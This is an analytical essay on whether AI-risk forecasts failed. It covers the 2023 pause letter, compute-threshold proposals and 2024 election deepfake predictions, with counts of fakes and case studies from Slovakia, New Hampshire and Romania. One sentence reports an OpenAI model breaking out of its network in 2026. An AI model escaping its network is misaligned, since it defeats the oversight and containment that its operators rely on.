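OpenAI could withhold GPT-2 on its own authority and reverse that decision at any time. The signatories of the March 2023 pause letter wanted every leading laboratory to halt at once, which didn't happen. The letter makes very few predictions, though critics often count it among the failed predictions about AI. They usually quote parts of it other than its one unhedged forecast.

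### What the letter contains

Staff of the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter, dated 22 March, after consulting Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI non-profits. The other signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) calls chiefly for all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. It asks for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies cannot arrange the pause quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe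 beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue.

The letter's factual claims are nearly all in the present tense. It says that AI systems with human-competitive intelligence "can pose profound risks to society and humanity", and that laboratories are in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their makers, can "understand, predict, or reliably control". It also says that nobody is planning for this with enough care and that current systems are becoming competitive with people at general tasks. Readers could dispute any of these claims in March 2023 without waiting to see what happened. The claim about control has held up best. By the summer of 2026 Sriram Krishnan, who has little sympathy for people worried about AI, was describing an OpenAI model that had broken out of its network.

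The letter then lists four questions, each beginning "Should we". The first is about letting machines flood the information channels with propaganda, and the second is about automating away all the jobs. The third is about developing nonhuman minds that "might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and the last is about risking the loss of control of our civilization. Rhetorical questions imply more than they state, and the drafters obviously wanted to alarm readers. But the questions give no date for any of the harms beyond "eventually".

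The letter does contain some urgent language about time. It quotes OpenAI's remark that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The letter agrees and adds, "That point is now." Both "now" and "6 months" refer to what the laboratories should do, not to when a disaster would happen.

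One passage is a plain forecast. In a list of things governments should build, the drafters included public bodies able to handle the "dramatic economic and political disruptions", especially to democracy, that they wrote AI "will cause". They attached no hedge or condition to this forecast, but they also gave no date and no measure of what would count as dramatic. That is a real weakness, but it does not make the forecast wrong. The forecast is undetermined and could stay that way for decades.

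### What critics say it predicted

Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* reported that the signatories had warned that "plowing ahead" would cause "profound risks to society and humanity". The phrase about risks is in the letter, but the drafters wrote that systems with human-competitive intelligence "can pose" them. Gizmodo's version turns a statement about what a class of technology could do into a warning about what would follow if the laboratories skipped this particular pause. The error is mild, because a warning that risks would certainly arise is not a prediction that harm would certainly occur.

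The magazine Reason (2023) put the letter at the end of a list of failed prophecies. S. Dillon Ripley of the Smithsonian Institution had forecast that 75% of living animal species would be extinct before 2000, and the geologist Colin Campbell had predicted in 2002 that oil production would peak around 2022, with war and starvation among the consequences. Reason advised taking fears about AI "with a grain of salt". That is sensible advice about any alarming claim, but the comparison does little to support it. We know Ripley and Campbell were wrong because each named an event and a date. The pause letter contained no dated prediction, and it came from different people writing about a different subject.

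*Where Did All the AI Doomers Go?*, an online essay that otherwise sympathises with the sceptics of AI, ends with the bluntest version of this criticism. It says that people who wanted a pause were embarrassed after they "lost the fight to pause anything, and then nothing bad happened". They did lose the fight, and no catastrophe followed, though "nothing bad" is too strong if it covers fraud and propaganda. The claim that they were embarrassed is doubtful, because it assumes that the signatories had said a catastrophe would follow if they lost.

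### The danger that urgency implies

A more careful critic can argue from the letter's demand rather than its wording. People don't ask a whole industry to stop its most important work immediately unless they think the danger is close. The industry carried on, stronger models came out, and there was no disaster. The critic can conclude that the people who made the demand misjudged the danger, even if they were careful not to put a forecast in writing.

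This is a good argument, and the usual reply, that precautions take time, only partly answers it. A town that needs years to raise its levee has to start long before it expects a flood. The Future of Life Institute wrote that the governance measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and hoped that a pause would help build the political will for them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, admitted that the six months had confused him until a colleague explained that he had signed because academics had begun to write papers on the safety of ChatGPT and newer models kept making their work out of date.

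But the time needed to write rules is a reason to start writing them, and it doesn't explain why everybody should stop training at the level of GPT-4 in the meantime. To ask for that, the drafters must have thought there was some appreciable chance that the next models would be dangerous. The institute more or less admitted this when it wrote that AI systems were growing more powerful and "we don't know their upper bound". It also assumed that artificial general intelligence would come "sooner than many expected", though it added that it might be wrong. In its *Response to the OSTP Request for Information*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research group, similarly considered the next generation of models likely enough to have dangerous capabilities to justify regulating them.

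The stronger that belief was, the more the years without a catastrophe count against it. Suppose the drafters thought each new generation of models had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Three harmless generations would then have a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, so the outcome would be no surprise. If they had put the chance at 50%, the same outcome would have a probability of only 12.5%. The outcome is therefore strong evidence against the 50% estimate but weak evidence against the 10% estimate. Critics can't show which view they have refuted because the letter gives no probability, and that is mainly the drafters' fault.

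The six months after the letter are a particularly poor test of its warnings, because OpenAI, the company most likely to produce a far more powerful model, was not yet trying to for much of that time. In April 2023 Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time.

### What the signatories believed

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), MIT students Struckman and Kupiec asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly all the early ones at MIT, sending 143 messages in total. They received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signatories.

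Almost none of the signatories who spoke to the students had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, did not believe anybody who signed "would actually expect a six-month pause". A large majority also did not foresee the apocalypse they found in parts of the letter. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" and told the students that "Doomsday is not upon us". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directs AI research at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

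They signed mostly to draw attention to their concerns. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist, wanted to reach regulators, since "a thousand signatures won't make a difference". The neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought the letter gave companies some cover for being cautious. Their fears were often ordinary. Vardi expected phishing emails to become more numerous and better written, and the 2024 experiment in which AI-written messages did as well as those of human experts supports the prediction about quality. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, worried that criminals would clone voices to fake kidnappings. Many expected AI to displace workers. James Koppel, a software researcher, was one of the few who worried most about extinction. He argued that nobody should build powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity.

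About three-quarters of the people contacted did not contribute, and those who did may have had the most complicated feelings about having signed. The interviews also took place mainly in late April and early May 2023, when it was already clear that the laboratories weren't stopping, which made it easy to say that one had never expected them to. However, Max Tegmark, the institute's president and the letter's chief organiser, also told The Guardian (2023) that September that he had not expected the letter to stop companies from working towards models more powerful than GPT-4.

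These answers make it hard to say that the signatories made a prediction that failed, but they also make the letter weaker evidence of expert opinion. The institute had advertised the signatures of more than 1,500 professors. If some of them disagreed with nearly every line, the total indicates how many professors wanted more caution but is poor evidence of how many believed the letter's claims.

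The letter did better as publicity. Six months later, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credited it with helping to make deep fears about AI respectable. By then voters were telling pollsters they were concerned, and the White House had obtained safety commitments from technology companies. It is hard to know how much of this the letter caused, because ChatGPT had been released only four months before it and would have worried people anyway.

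### The objections of 2023

The letter's early opponents could not point to failed predictions, so they argued with its contents. The first work in the letter's references is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues about the harms of large language models. Bender, Gebru and co-authors replied within days that the letter was itself hype. In their view, it credited the models with powers they did not have and distracted readers from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking other people's data and concentrating power. They did agree with some of its recommendations, including the labelling of synthetic media. The Future of Life Institute answered that it was also deeply concerned about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, though the letter's specific requests to stop training applied only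 to future models.

Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's deep-learning team, and Yann LeCun of Meta argued against the pause in an online discussion that April. Ng thought that only governments could enforce it, and that having them halt a technology they did not understand would set a terrible precedent. LeCun wanted to regulate products but not research. He thought it was too early to worry about making human-level AI safe when nobody had a design for it. His objection also assumed that such systems were still a long way off, a forecast that was no easier to check than the letter's.

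Aaronson, who was then working at OpenAI, found a contradiction among the letter's supporters, because some of those alarmed by GPT-4 had recently ridiculed such models as unimpressive. If GPT-4 was dangerous because it was too stupid, he wrote, then GPT-5 should be smarter and therefore safer, and the laboratories ought to hurry. If it was dangerous because it was too smart, the critics should say so. Someone might reasonably fear both, because a system can be clever enough for people to rely on and still make bad mistakes. But a supporter with that view needed to explain it, and the letter contains no such explanation.

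### Three texts that critics add to the charge

Critics often treat the letter as one of several doomsday predictions from the same year. The best known of the others is the one-sentence statement on extinction that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023. It doesn't say when extinction might happen and, unlike the pause letter, proposes no measure. That made it easy for Altman and Amodei to sign, although neither had signed the pause letter. The statement compares the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Few people think that decades without a nuclear war make preventing one a poor priority, so a few quiet years with AI do little to discredit the statement.

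Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in TIME, published in the same month as the pause letter, is much bolder. Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted to shut down all large training runs indefinitely. He wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He gave a definite event a high probability, but only if someone builds such an AI. Nobody has yet, so his warning can't be judged right or wrong. His critics can fairly complain that he has repeatedly declined to say when such an AI will arrive, which protects him from error.

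But he was not predicting that the models of 2023 would kill anyone. A year after the article, his own institute, MIRI (2024), wrote in a submission to the US Commerce Department that current systems probably did not pose that kind of risk.

In May 2023, Hinton estimated with little confidence that AI would become smarter than people in 5 to 20 years. That range doesn't begin until 2028, and he was not predicting when a disaster would happen.

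### Thresholds that released models had already passed

The charge is stronger against some of the people who wanted to regulate AI by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety proposed rules for "powerful AI systems" to a US government agency, and one suggested threshold for these systems was 10^23 operations. The center itself said this was roughly what GPT-3 had needed, which OpenAI had trained in 2020.

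The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023) was a plan for the European Union's AI Act. The think tank wanted the heaviest duties to fall on cutting-edge "Type-II" models, which it expected to involve about ten companies. This tier also started at 10^23 operations. Developers would have to be able to withdraw a model after releasing it, which is impossible with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

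Such models were already above the line. A common rule of thumb multiplies a model's parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text, and then by six. Llama 2, which Meta had published two months before The Future Society's plan, had 70 billion parameters and learned from 2 trillion tokens. That gives

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 operations,

or about eight times the limit.

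A third group, the Center for AI Policy, wanted a licensing authority for advanced models. Its first definition of "frontier AI" included any model trained on more than a trillion tokens, or scoring above 70% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. In the discussion of *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*, critics pointed out that nearly every recent open model met the first test, and that dozens of modified versions of Llama 2 met the second. Thomas Larsen defended the plan, replying that the law needed a concrete definition and that it was "probable that none of the current models are capable of catastrophe". The authority would have the power to refuse a licence to any model that might be capable of causing one.

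One participant in the discussion argued for starting with a low limit on training computation. If training methods become twice as efficient every year, in ten years a developer will need only about a thousandth of the computation (1/2^10) to get the same result. A model that would take 10^27 operations today would then take 10^24. The participant added that the group ought to admit that a limit low enough to remain useful would soon apply to most people who work with generative AI.

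Larsen's concession about current models means that the limits were not forecasts of catastrophe. But he also thought it plausible that models somewhat better than Llama 2 could be "bootstrapped into something dangerous". Developers have since published many better models, and nobody is known to have caused a catastrophe by bootstrapping one. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the non-profit Palisade Research, wanted the government to stop the release of Llama 2, and thought the model more likely to cause over a billion dollars of damage than under a million. Nobody has traced damage on anything like that scale to Llama 2. Ladish gave no deadline, but better free models have long since replaced Llama 2 and it has little use left, so it is fairest to call his forecast wrong.

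The limits were precautions, and rather poor ones. Their advocates thought the models just above the limits were probably harmless, yet the restrictions would have affected thousands of researchers and hobbyists, some of whom were using open models to study safety. The proposals also meant that critics of AI safety no longer had to invent a prediction, because they could truthfully say that somebody had wanted to restrict a harmless model.

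The limits soon rose. The Center for AI Policy dropped the test based on training text after the criticism and promised to exempt existing open models. When Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, the center's *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024) put the threshold for a full licence at 10^26 operations. According to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, the European Union set the limit in its own law at 10^25.

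| Operations | Proposal or law | A model above that level |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, 2023 | Llama 2 (8.4 × 10^23) |
| 3 × 10^24 | Center for AI Policy's "high risk" class, early 2024 | Falcon 180B (3.8 × 10^24) |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Llama 3.1 (3.8 × 10^25) |
| 10^26 | Center for AI Policy's full licence, July 2024 | Several later models |

A thousandfold increase in about a year looks like an admission that the first numbers were far too low. The later ones are not necessarily right either, and Rohit Krishnan observed that companies have now passed 10^26 as well.

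### The demand in 2026

The institute behind the letter did not scale back its demands. Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre (2023), argued in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* that governments should set hard limits on computation and enforce them through the hardware. In 2025 the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. That statement has about 134,000 signatures on the institute's website, more than four times as many as the pause letter.

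The bigger change has been inside the companies. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. They wanted the means to slow development but did not yet ask anyone to use them. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. Of the four, only Musk had signed the 2023 letter.

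Amodei detailed his plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), which called for outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause. Axios reported in December 2026 that Sacks had dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", the same accusation he had made against Anthropic a year earlier.

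None of this shows that the drafters were right to write "now" in 2023. Amodei and Altman reached a similar view more than three years later, about far more capable systems, so a critic can fairly say that the letter was early by their reckoning. But the drafters wanted to use the pause to develop ways of checking such systems, and much of that work remains undone. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* examined a regulatory framework proposed by OpenAI and found that the framework's measurement methods, thresholds and arrangements for outside assessors were much less developed than its provisions for overriding other laws. Anthropic published its own framework eight days after OpenAI's, and Amodei proposed a testing regime modelled on the one for aircraft.

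Amodei also announced in November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. It is about a quarter as long as the pause the letter demanded and applies to one company, where smaller-scale research is continuing. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A delay by a single company gains little time if its rivals keep going, which is presumably why the 2023 letter called for a pause by "all key actors".

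## Forecasts of deepfake disruption in the 2024 elections

The pause letter's question about machine-made propaganda had no date, but in 2023 several other people warned of the same danger in the 2024 elections, so their forecasts are easier to test than anything in the letter. The boldest forecasts were wrong. Fakes appeared in many countries, but researchers who looked for them found surprisingly few, and nobody has shown that one of them decided a national result. However, most of the forecasters were not AI safety researchers, and two of the best-known warnings were mainly about something other than deepfakes.

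### What people forecast

The most memorable phrase came from *The A.I. Dilemma*, a talk that Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin gave on 9 March 2023. They had founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit known for its campaign against the harms of social media. Raskin said in the talk that "2024 will be the last human election". Taken literally, this means that 2024 would be the last election people still decided for themselves, not that disaster would strike that year. According to the transcript in The Singju Post, Raskin explained that humans might stay on as figureheads, but "whoever has the greater compute power will win". He said that AI would write the campaign messages and test them on the whole population, and that bots would spend "the next six years", until 2029, building relationships with voters to persuade them.

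Harris told the same audience that he and Raskin had not been talking about deepfakes. This was not quite right, since Raskin had just played a cloned voice and declared, without hedging, that 2023 was "the year that all content-based verification breaks". That claim was wrong, as journalists and fact-checkers went on exposing fakes throughout 2024.

In June 2023 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said that the 2024 elections "are going to be a mess" because social media companies were not protecting people from false AI-generated material, as quoted in Fox Business' *Ex-Google CEO says 2024 elections 'will be a mess'*. In Axios' *The 2024 presidential race is the AI election* (2023), he said that "you can't trust anything that you see or hear". By October he expected the elections in India, the United States and Europe to be full of AI fakes, according to the Harvard Gazette's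 *A tech warning* (2023). Schmidt named a year and did not hedge, but "a mess" is hard for others to check.

Altman was more guarded when he testified to the Senate in May 2023. Senator Josh Hawley asked whether campaigns or foreign governments could use language models to predict voters' opinions and then work out how to influence them. *Senate Hearing 118-037* records Altman's answer that this was "one of my areas of greatest concern". He was worried about the models' ability to manipulate and persuade, and to provide "one-on-one, you know, interactive disinformation". He said he was nervous because an election was coming the next year and the models were improving. He also expected people to adapt, as they had learned to distrust Photoshopped pictures, although this would be "like that, but on steroids". Altman described what the models could do but did not say that anything would happen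 in 2024, and the one-on-one persuasion he described is a different danger from fake video.

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum's *Global risks 2024* (2024) drew on the views of nearly 1,500 risk experts, policymakers and industry leaders, and ranked false information first among the world's risks over the next two years. Its forecasts varied in strength. The Forum wrote that misinformation "may radically disrupt electoral processes in several economies over the next two years", but that synthetic content "will manipulate individuals, damage economies and fracture societies" in the same period. It also thought that overlapping campaigns would "likely" overwhelm social media companies.

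The top risk in the Forum's ranking was misinformation of every kind, including the kind people make by hand, though people who quote the ranking often treat it as a verdict on AI. The same respondents ranked "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 29th. A separate question asked them to choose up to five risks most likely to cause a global crisis in 2024, and 53% included AI-generated misinformation. That figure is the share of respondents who chose it, not the probability that it would happen.

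### How far these were safety experts' forecasts

None of these forecasters was primarily an AI safety researcher. Altman comes closest, since he runs a company that employs such researchers, and his testimony must be included if company heads count as safety experts. Harris and Raskin are campaigners who opened their talk with a survey about human extinction but then said the "AGI apocalypse" was not their subject. Schmidt is a technology executive and investor, and the Forum had polled people concerned with many kinds of risk, from drought to debt.

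The fear was also common among politicians and in universities. Hawley had raised it before Altman did. Harvard Magazine (2023) reported that Nancy Gibbs, the director of Harvard's Shorenstein Center on media and politics, told an audience in October 2023 that history would look back on 2024 as the first AI election.

At least one prominent safety expert made a similar prediction. Hinton told The New York Times in May 2023 that he expected false photos, videos and text to flood the internet, until the average person would "not be able to know what is true anymore". He gave no date, so the 2024 elections don't prove him wrong. Critics can fairly say that safety experts shared a popular fear, but it is much less fair to present the failed forecast as typical of them, since a former head of Google stated it more boldly than any of them did.

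### The people who doubted it beforehand

Some misinformation specialists argued before the elections that the fear was exaggerated. In October 2023 Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier published *Misinformation Reloaded?*, which answered the main reasons for expecting AI to make misinformation worse. The paper accepted that AI would increase the supply, but argued that the internet already held far more misinformation than anyone could read and that most people saw little of it. The small group who consumed a lot did so because they wanted it, and they already had plenty. More realistic fakes would add little, since a real photograph with a false caption can already mislead people. The evidence that tailoring messages to each voter worked was weak, and somebody would still have to get those messages in front of voters.

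Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, had made a similar argument earlier that year. When Meta released its first LLaMA model, they predicted that it would not cause a tidal wave of misinformation, because the hard part of an influence campaign is distribution, which AI does not make easier.

Harris and Raskin also got a prompt reply in *Clowns to the Left, Jokers to the Right*, a spring 2023 issue of the newsletter The Connector. It called their forecast "off the wall" and objected that they credited tools with power that belongs to states and corporations. It also pointed out that they had misused a statistic. They had told audiences that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from uncontrolled AI, but only about a fifth of the 738 researchers surveyed had answered that question. The newsletter accepted their warning that scammers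 would use cloned voices.

By May 2024, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, had looked at 112 national elections held since January 2023 and found signs of AI interference in only 19, or about 17%, TechInformed reported. Its researchers still warned that fakes could be used to harass candidates and could make people trust information less. But anyone still predicting chaos in that year's remaining elections had to explain why so little had happened in the previous sixteen months.

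### What the counts found

Kapoor and Narayanan checked their own prediction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They took all 78 cases from WIRED magazine's list of AI-made political content in elections worldwide in 2024. For each case, they asked whether anyone had intended to deceive and, if so, how much it would have cost to make similar content without AI.

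Kapoor and Narayanan found no intention to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a cloned one to speak to voters. Journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters so that the government could not punish human ones. Four of the other 39 cases were financial scams that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 political deceptions. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that each deceptive item would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make with an actor, a voice impersonator or ordinary editing software. One video on the list was made with a hired actor and involved no AI.

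The cost estimate is weaker evidence than it seems, because a campaign that can easily spend a few hundred dollars on one fake can't spend that on each of 100,000, and OpenAI's worry about GPT-2 had been production on that scale. A better argument is that nobody found anything like that number. Propagandists also seemed content with "cheap fakes", which need no AI. Someone cut the word "not" out of a speech by the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory. The News Literacy Project, which catalogued false claims about the US election, found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-made ones, and in Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one.

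Meta's figures are consistent with this. In *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections*, Nick Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms around the year's major elections. He also wrote that Meta had shut down about 20 covert influence operations that year and that such networks had made "incremental" gains from using AI.

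The 1% is AI content on political and social topics as a share of fact-checked misinformation on all topics. If a fifth of the fact-checked items had been political, AI could have made up as much as 5% of those. Fact-checkers also choose what to check, and a popular fake counts the same as one that hardly anybody saw. Meta had an obvious interest in reporting few problems. Clegg himself noted that some operations had moved to platforms with fewer safeguards, and that fake videos about the US election that American intelligence agencies linked to Russia had appeared on X and Telegram instead.

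Researchers with less at stake reached much the same conclusion. The Turing Institute found 16 cases that went viral in the British general election and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). The European Commission's *Known information interference operations during the June 2024 elections* (2024) recorded no major operation capable of disrupting the European vote. The International Panel on the Information Environment, an independent scientific body, found 215 instances of deepfake disinformation across all 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024, or about four per country, according to CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*.

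In *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues at Northwestern and Bar-Ilan universities analysed 231 deepfake images, videos and audio clips they had collected from social media around the US presidential election.

| Count | Where | Period | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The WIRED list | Worldwide | 2024 | 78 |
| German Marshall Fund | Worldwide | From September 2023 | 133 |
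| International Panel on the Information Environment | 50 countries | 2024 | 215 |
| Postiglione and colleagues | United States only | May to December 2024 | 231 |

The longest list covers a single country, so the worldwide totals must be far from complete. They probably reflect how hard people looked and what they chose to include as much as how many fakes there were. Even so, a few hundred fakes is a small number for a country of more than 300 million people, and far fewer than an election flooded with fakes would have produced.

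### What a count cannot see

Private messages are the largest gap in the evidence. In India, Brazil and much of Africa, people share political news through WhatsApp, and outsiders cannot search those messages. The World Economic Forum had expected disinformation to spread through such channels. Meta supported a tipline in India where users could forward suspicious recordings, but it would not have received fakes that nobody suspected.

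The same problem affects every list, because a list of known fakes is a list of fakes that somebody exposed. Biologists who can't count every fish in a lake make two separate catches and see how many fish turn up in both, and in principle the same method would work here. Suppose that two independent lists of 78 and 133 fakes had 50 entries in common. The estimated total would be

78 × 133 / 50 ≈ 207.

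If the lists shared only 20, the estimate would be about 519. But their compilers read many of the same news stories, so the lists are not really independent and the estimate is too low. Neither list would include a fake good enough to fool everybody.

Counts of deepfakes also leave out the harm done by fakes that nobody believes and by the mere possibility of fakes. In August 2024 Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at a Harris rally was AI-generated. In Britain, a parliamentary candidate received abuse after people accused him of being an AI invention because his profile picture looked edited. Stockwell, who described that case in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, blamed exaggerated talk of AI threats for creating the conditions in which such rumours thrive. Stockwell also described deepfake pornography of female British politicians, several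 of whom said that it had made them feel sick. Such pornography may discourage women from standing for office even if it never changes a vote.

Stockwell found "no conclusive evidence" that AI-made falsehoods had meaningfully affected any result in 2024. The hardest gap to fill in this evidence is a comparison, because nobody can rerun an election without AI. An effect too small for a poll to detect could also decide a close election. Trump won Wisconsin by about 29,400 votes out of 3.4 million, so the result would have changed if about 14,700 voters, or 0.43%, had switched sides. A poll of 10,000 people, with a margin of error of about one percentage point, could not detect that shift.

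This uncertainty leaves only the modest versions of the forecast unresolved. If Schmidt had said that fakes might shift a fraction of a percent of the vote somewhere, we couldn't tell whether he was right. But he said that the elections would be a mess and that people could not trust anything they saw or heard, and disruption on that scale could be detected without precise measurement.

### Slovakia, New Hampshire and Romania

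Three cases come up whenever people argue that deepfakes did disrupt elections.

A suspected deepfake in Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election made many people fear for the elections of 2024. Two days before the vote on 30 September, a recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the election with the journalist Monika Tódová. Both said it was fake, and fact-checkers found signs that it was AI-generated. It appeared during the legally required silence before the vote, when the media could do little to rebut it. Šimečka's party lost to Robert Fico's party, Smer, by 18% to 23%, after polls had shown a close race.

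The recording may have changed some votes, but nobody knows how many. Many reports suggested that it had caused Šimečka's defeat, but exit polls still showed Progressive Slovakia ahead among people who had just voted, when the recording had been circulating for two days. The surveys were evidently overestimating the party for some other reason, perhaps because Fico's supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters, so the gap between the polls and the result is poor evidence of a late swing. In *Beyond the Deepfake Hype* (2024), Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik argued that commentators had paid too much attention to the technology and too little to Slovak voters' deep distrust of institutions and to politicians who had spread pro-Russian falsehoods for years.

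On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for one of Biden's rivals, admitted he was behind it and said he had wanted to draw attention to the danger of AI. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, though a jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025. Nobody has measured how many people stayed at home because of the call, but Biden, whose name was not on the ballot, won easily with write-in votes. Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that the call used a fixed recording, so a human impersonator could have made it. The call was a serious attempt to keep people from voting, but a fairly ordinary investigation exposed it within weeks.

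Fakes also appeared in Taiwan's election that month. Microsoft attributed them to a China-based group and said this was the first time it had confirmed a state using AI-made material to influence a foreign election. Carr and Köhler (2024), in *AI-pocalypse Now?*, noted that people quickly uncovered and debunked the deceptions in both places.

Romania is the only one of the three where a court annulled the election. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with little support in most polls, came first in the presidential vote of 24 November 2024 with 23%. The Constitutional Court issued its ruling on 6 December, two days before the run-off. Declassified intelligence documents described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become active shortly before the vote, and large payments to influencers, although Georgescu had declared no campaign spending.

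The documents on Romania's election mainly described coordinated accounts, hidden money and TikTok's own recommendation system. They did not describe a deepfake that deceived voters. Some writers have nonetheless listed Romania as an election that AI overturned, because the court's ruling mentions the improper use of "artificial intelligence" along with other digital technologies. Nobody knows how many votes the online campaign brought in. Journalists at the Romanian news site Snoop reported that a mainstream party had paid for one of the TikTok campaigns, which ended up helping Georgescu. When Romania voted again in May 2025, with Georgescu barred, another nationalist won 41% in the first round before losing the run-off, which shows that many voters wanted a candidate like Georgescu.

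The World Economic Forum can claim partial credit for Romania, because its headline warning covered misinformation of all kinds and an annulled election is a radical disruption. But it had written of "several economies", and when its two-year forecast period ended in January 2026 there was only one clear example. Its unhedged claim that synthetic content would "fracture societies" seems to have been wrong, since nobody has identified a society that synthetic content fractured. Schmidt's forecast failed for a simpler reason, which is that it was about fakes and Romania's crisis was not.

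### Did the fakes arrive late?

These forecasts may have been early or mistaken, depending partly on why there were so few fakes. Kapoor and Narayanan think demand limits the number of fakes, because people accept false stories that suit what they already believe, and crude ones are good enough for that. If they are right, the forecasts were mistaken rather than early, and better and cheaper fakes will not change much.

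*Generative Propaganda* (2025), a different work from the study of the Russian-linked news site with the same title, offers another explanation. It found that influencers and political consultants often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote a candidate, because a hidden fake could bring them legal trouble or damage their reputation. In Indonesia, for example, supporters of Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, used AI to turn him into a lovable cartoon. If fear of the consequences was what held people back, the restraint could disappear once everybody else was doing it. (The companies' agreements and rules from before the vote may also have helped.)

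The US midterm elections of November 2026 give this second explanation some support. Political groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, according to Poynter figures that Nieman Lab reported that month. This was more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, so the 2024 total must have been only about $60,000. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party were behind about 90% of the ads. Some ads used AI in place of stock footage, but others were deepfakes, including an invented monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. Fortune reported that by 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70% of which did not disclose it.

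This is a big change in two years, and it partly vindicates one element of Schmidt's forecast, since campaigns did adopt AI-made material on a large scale, though later than he predicted. It does not establish the disruption he predicted, because spending on these ads is weak evidence of how many viewers they deceived and no evidence of how many votes they changed. Most of the ads also came from organised political groups, and voters who know that an attack ad comes from the other side have a reason to doubt it. The claim that fakes would disrupt elections in 2024 remains wrong unless somebody identifies one that they did disrupt.

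The Alan Turing Institute found that in elections outside the United States in 2025, people were using AI to reduce turnout, run election-related scams and feed false information to chatbots. It also found that the more sophisticated disinformation was becoming harder to debunk.

### Persuasion without fakes

Altman's worry about "interactive disinformation" has held up better than Schmidt's about fakes, because experiments have since shown that a chatbot can change people's political opinions by arguing with them. It can do this without impersonating anyone, even when people know they are talking to a machine.

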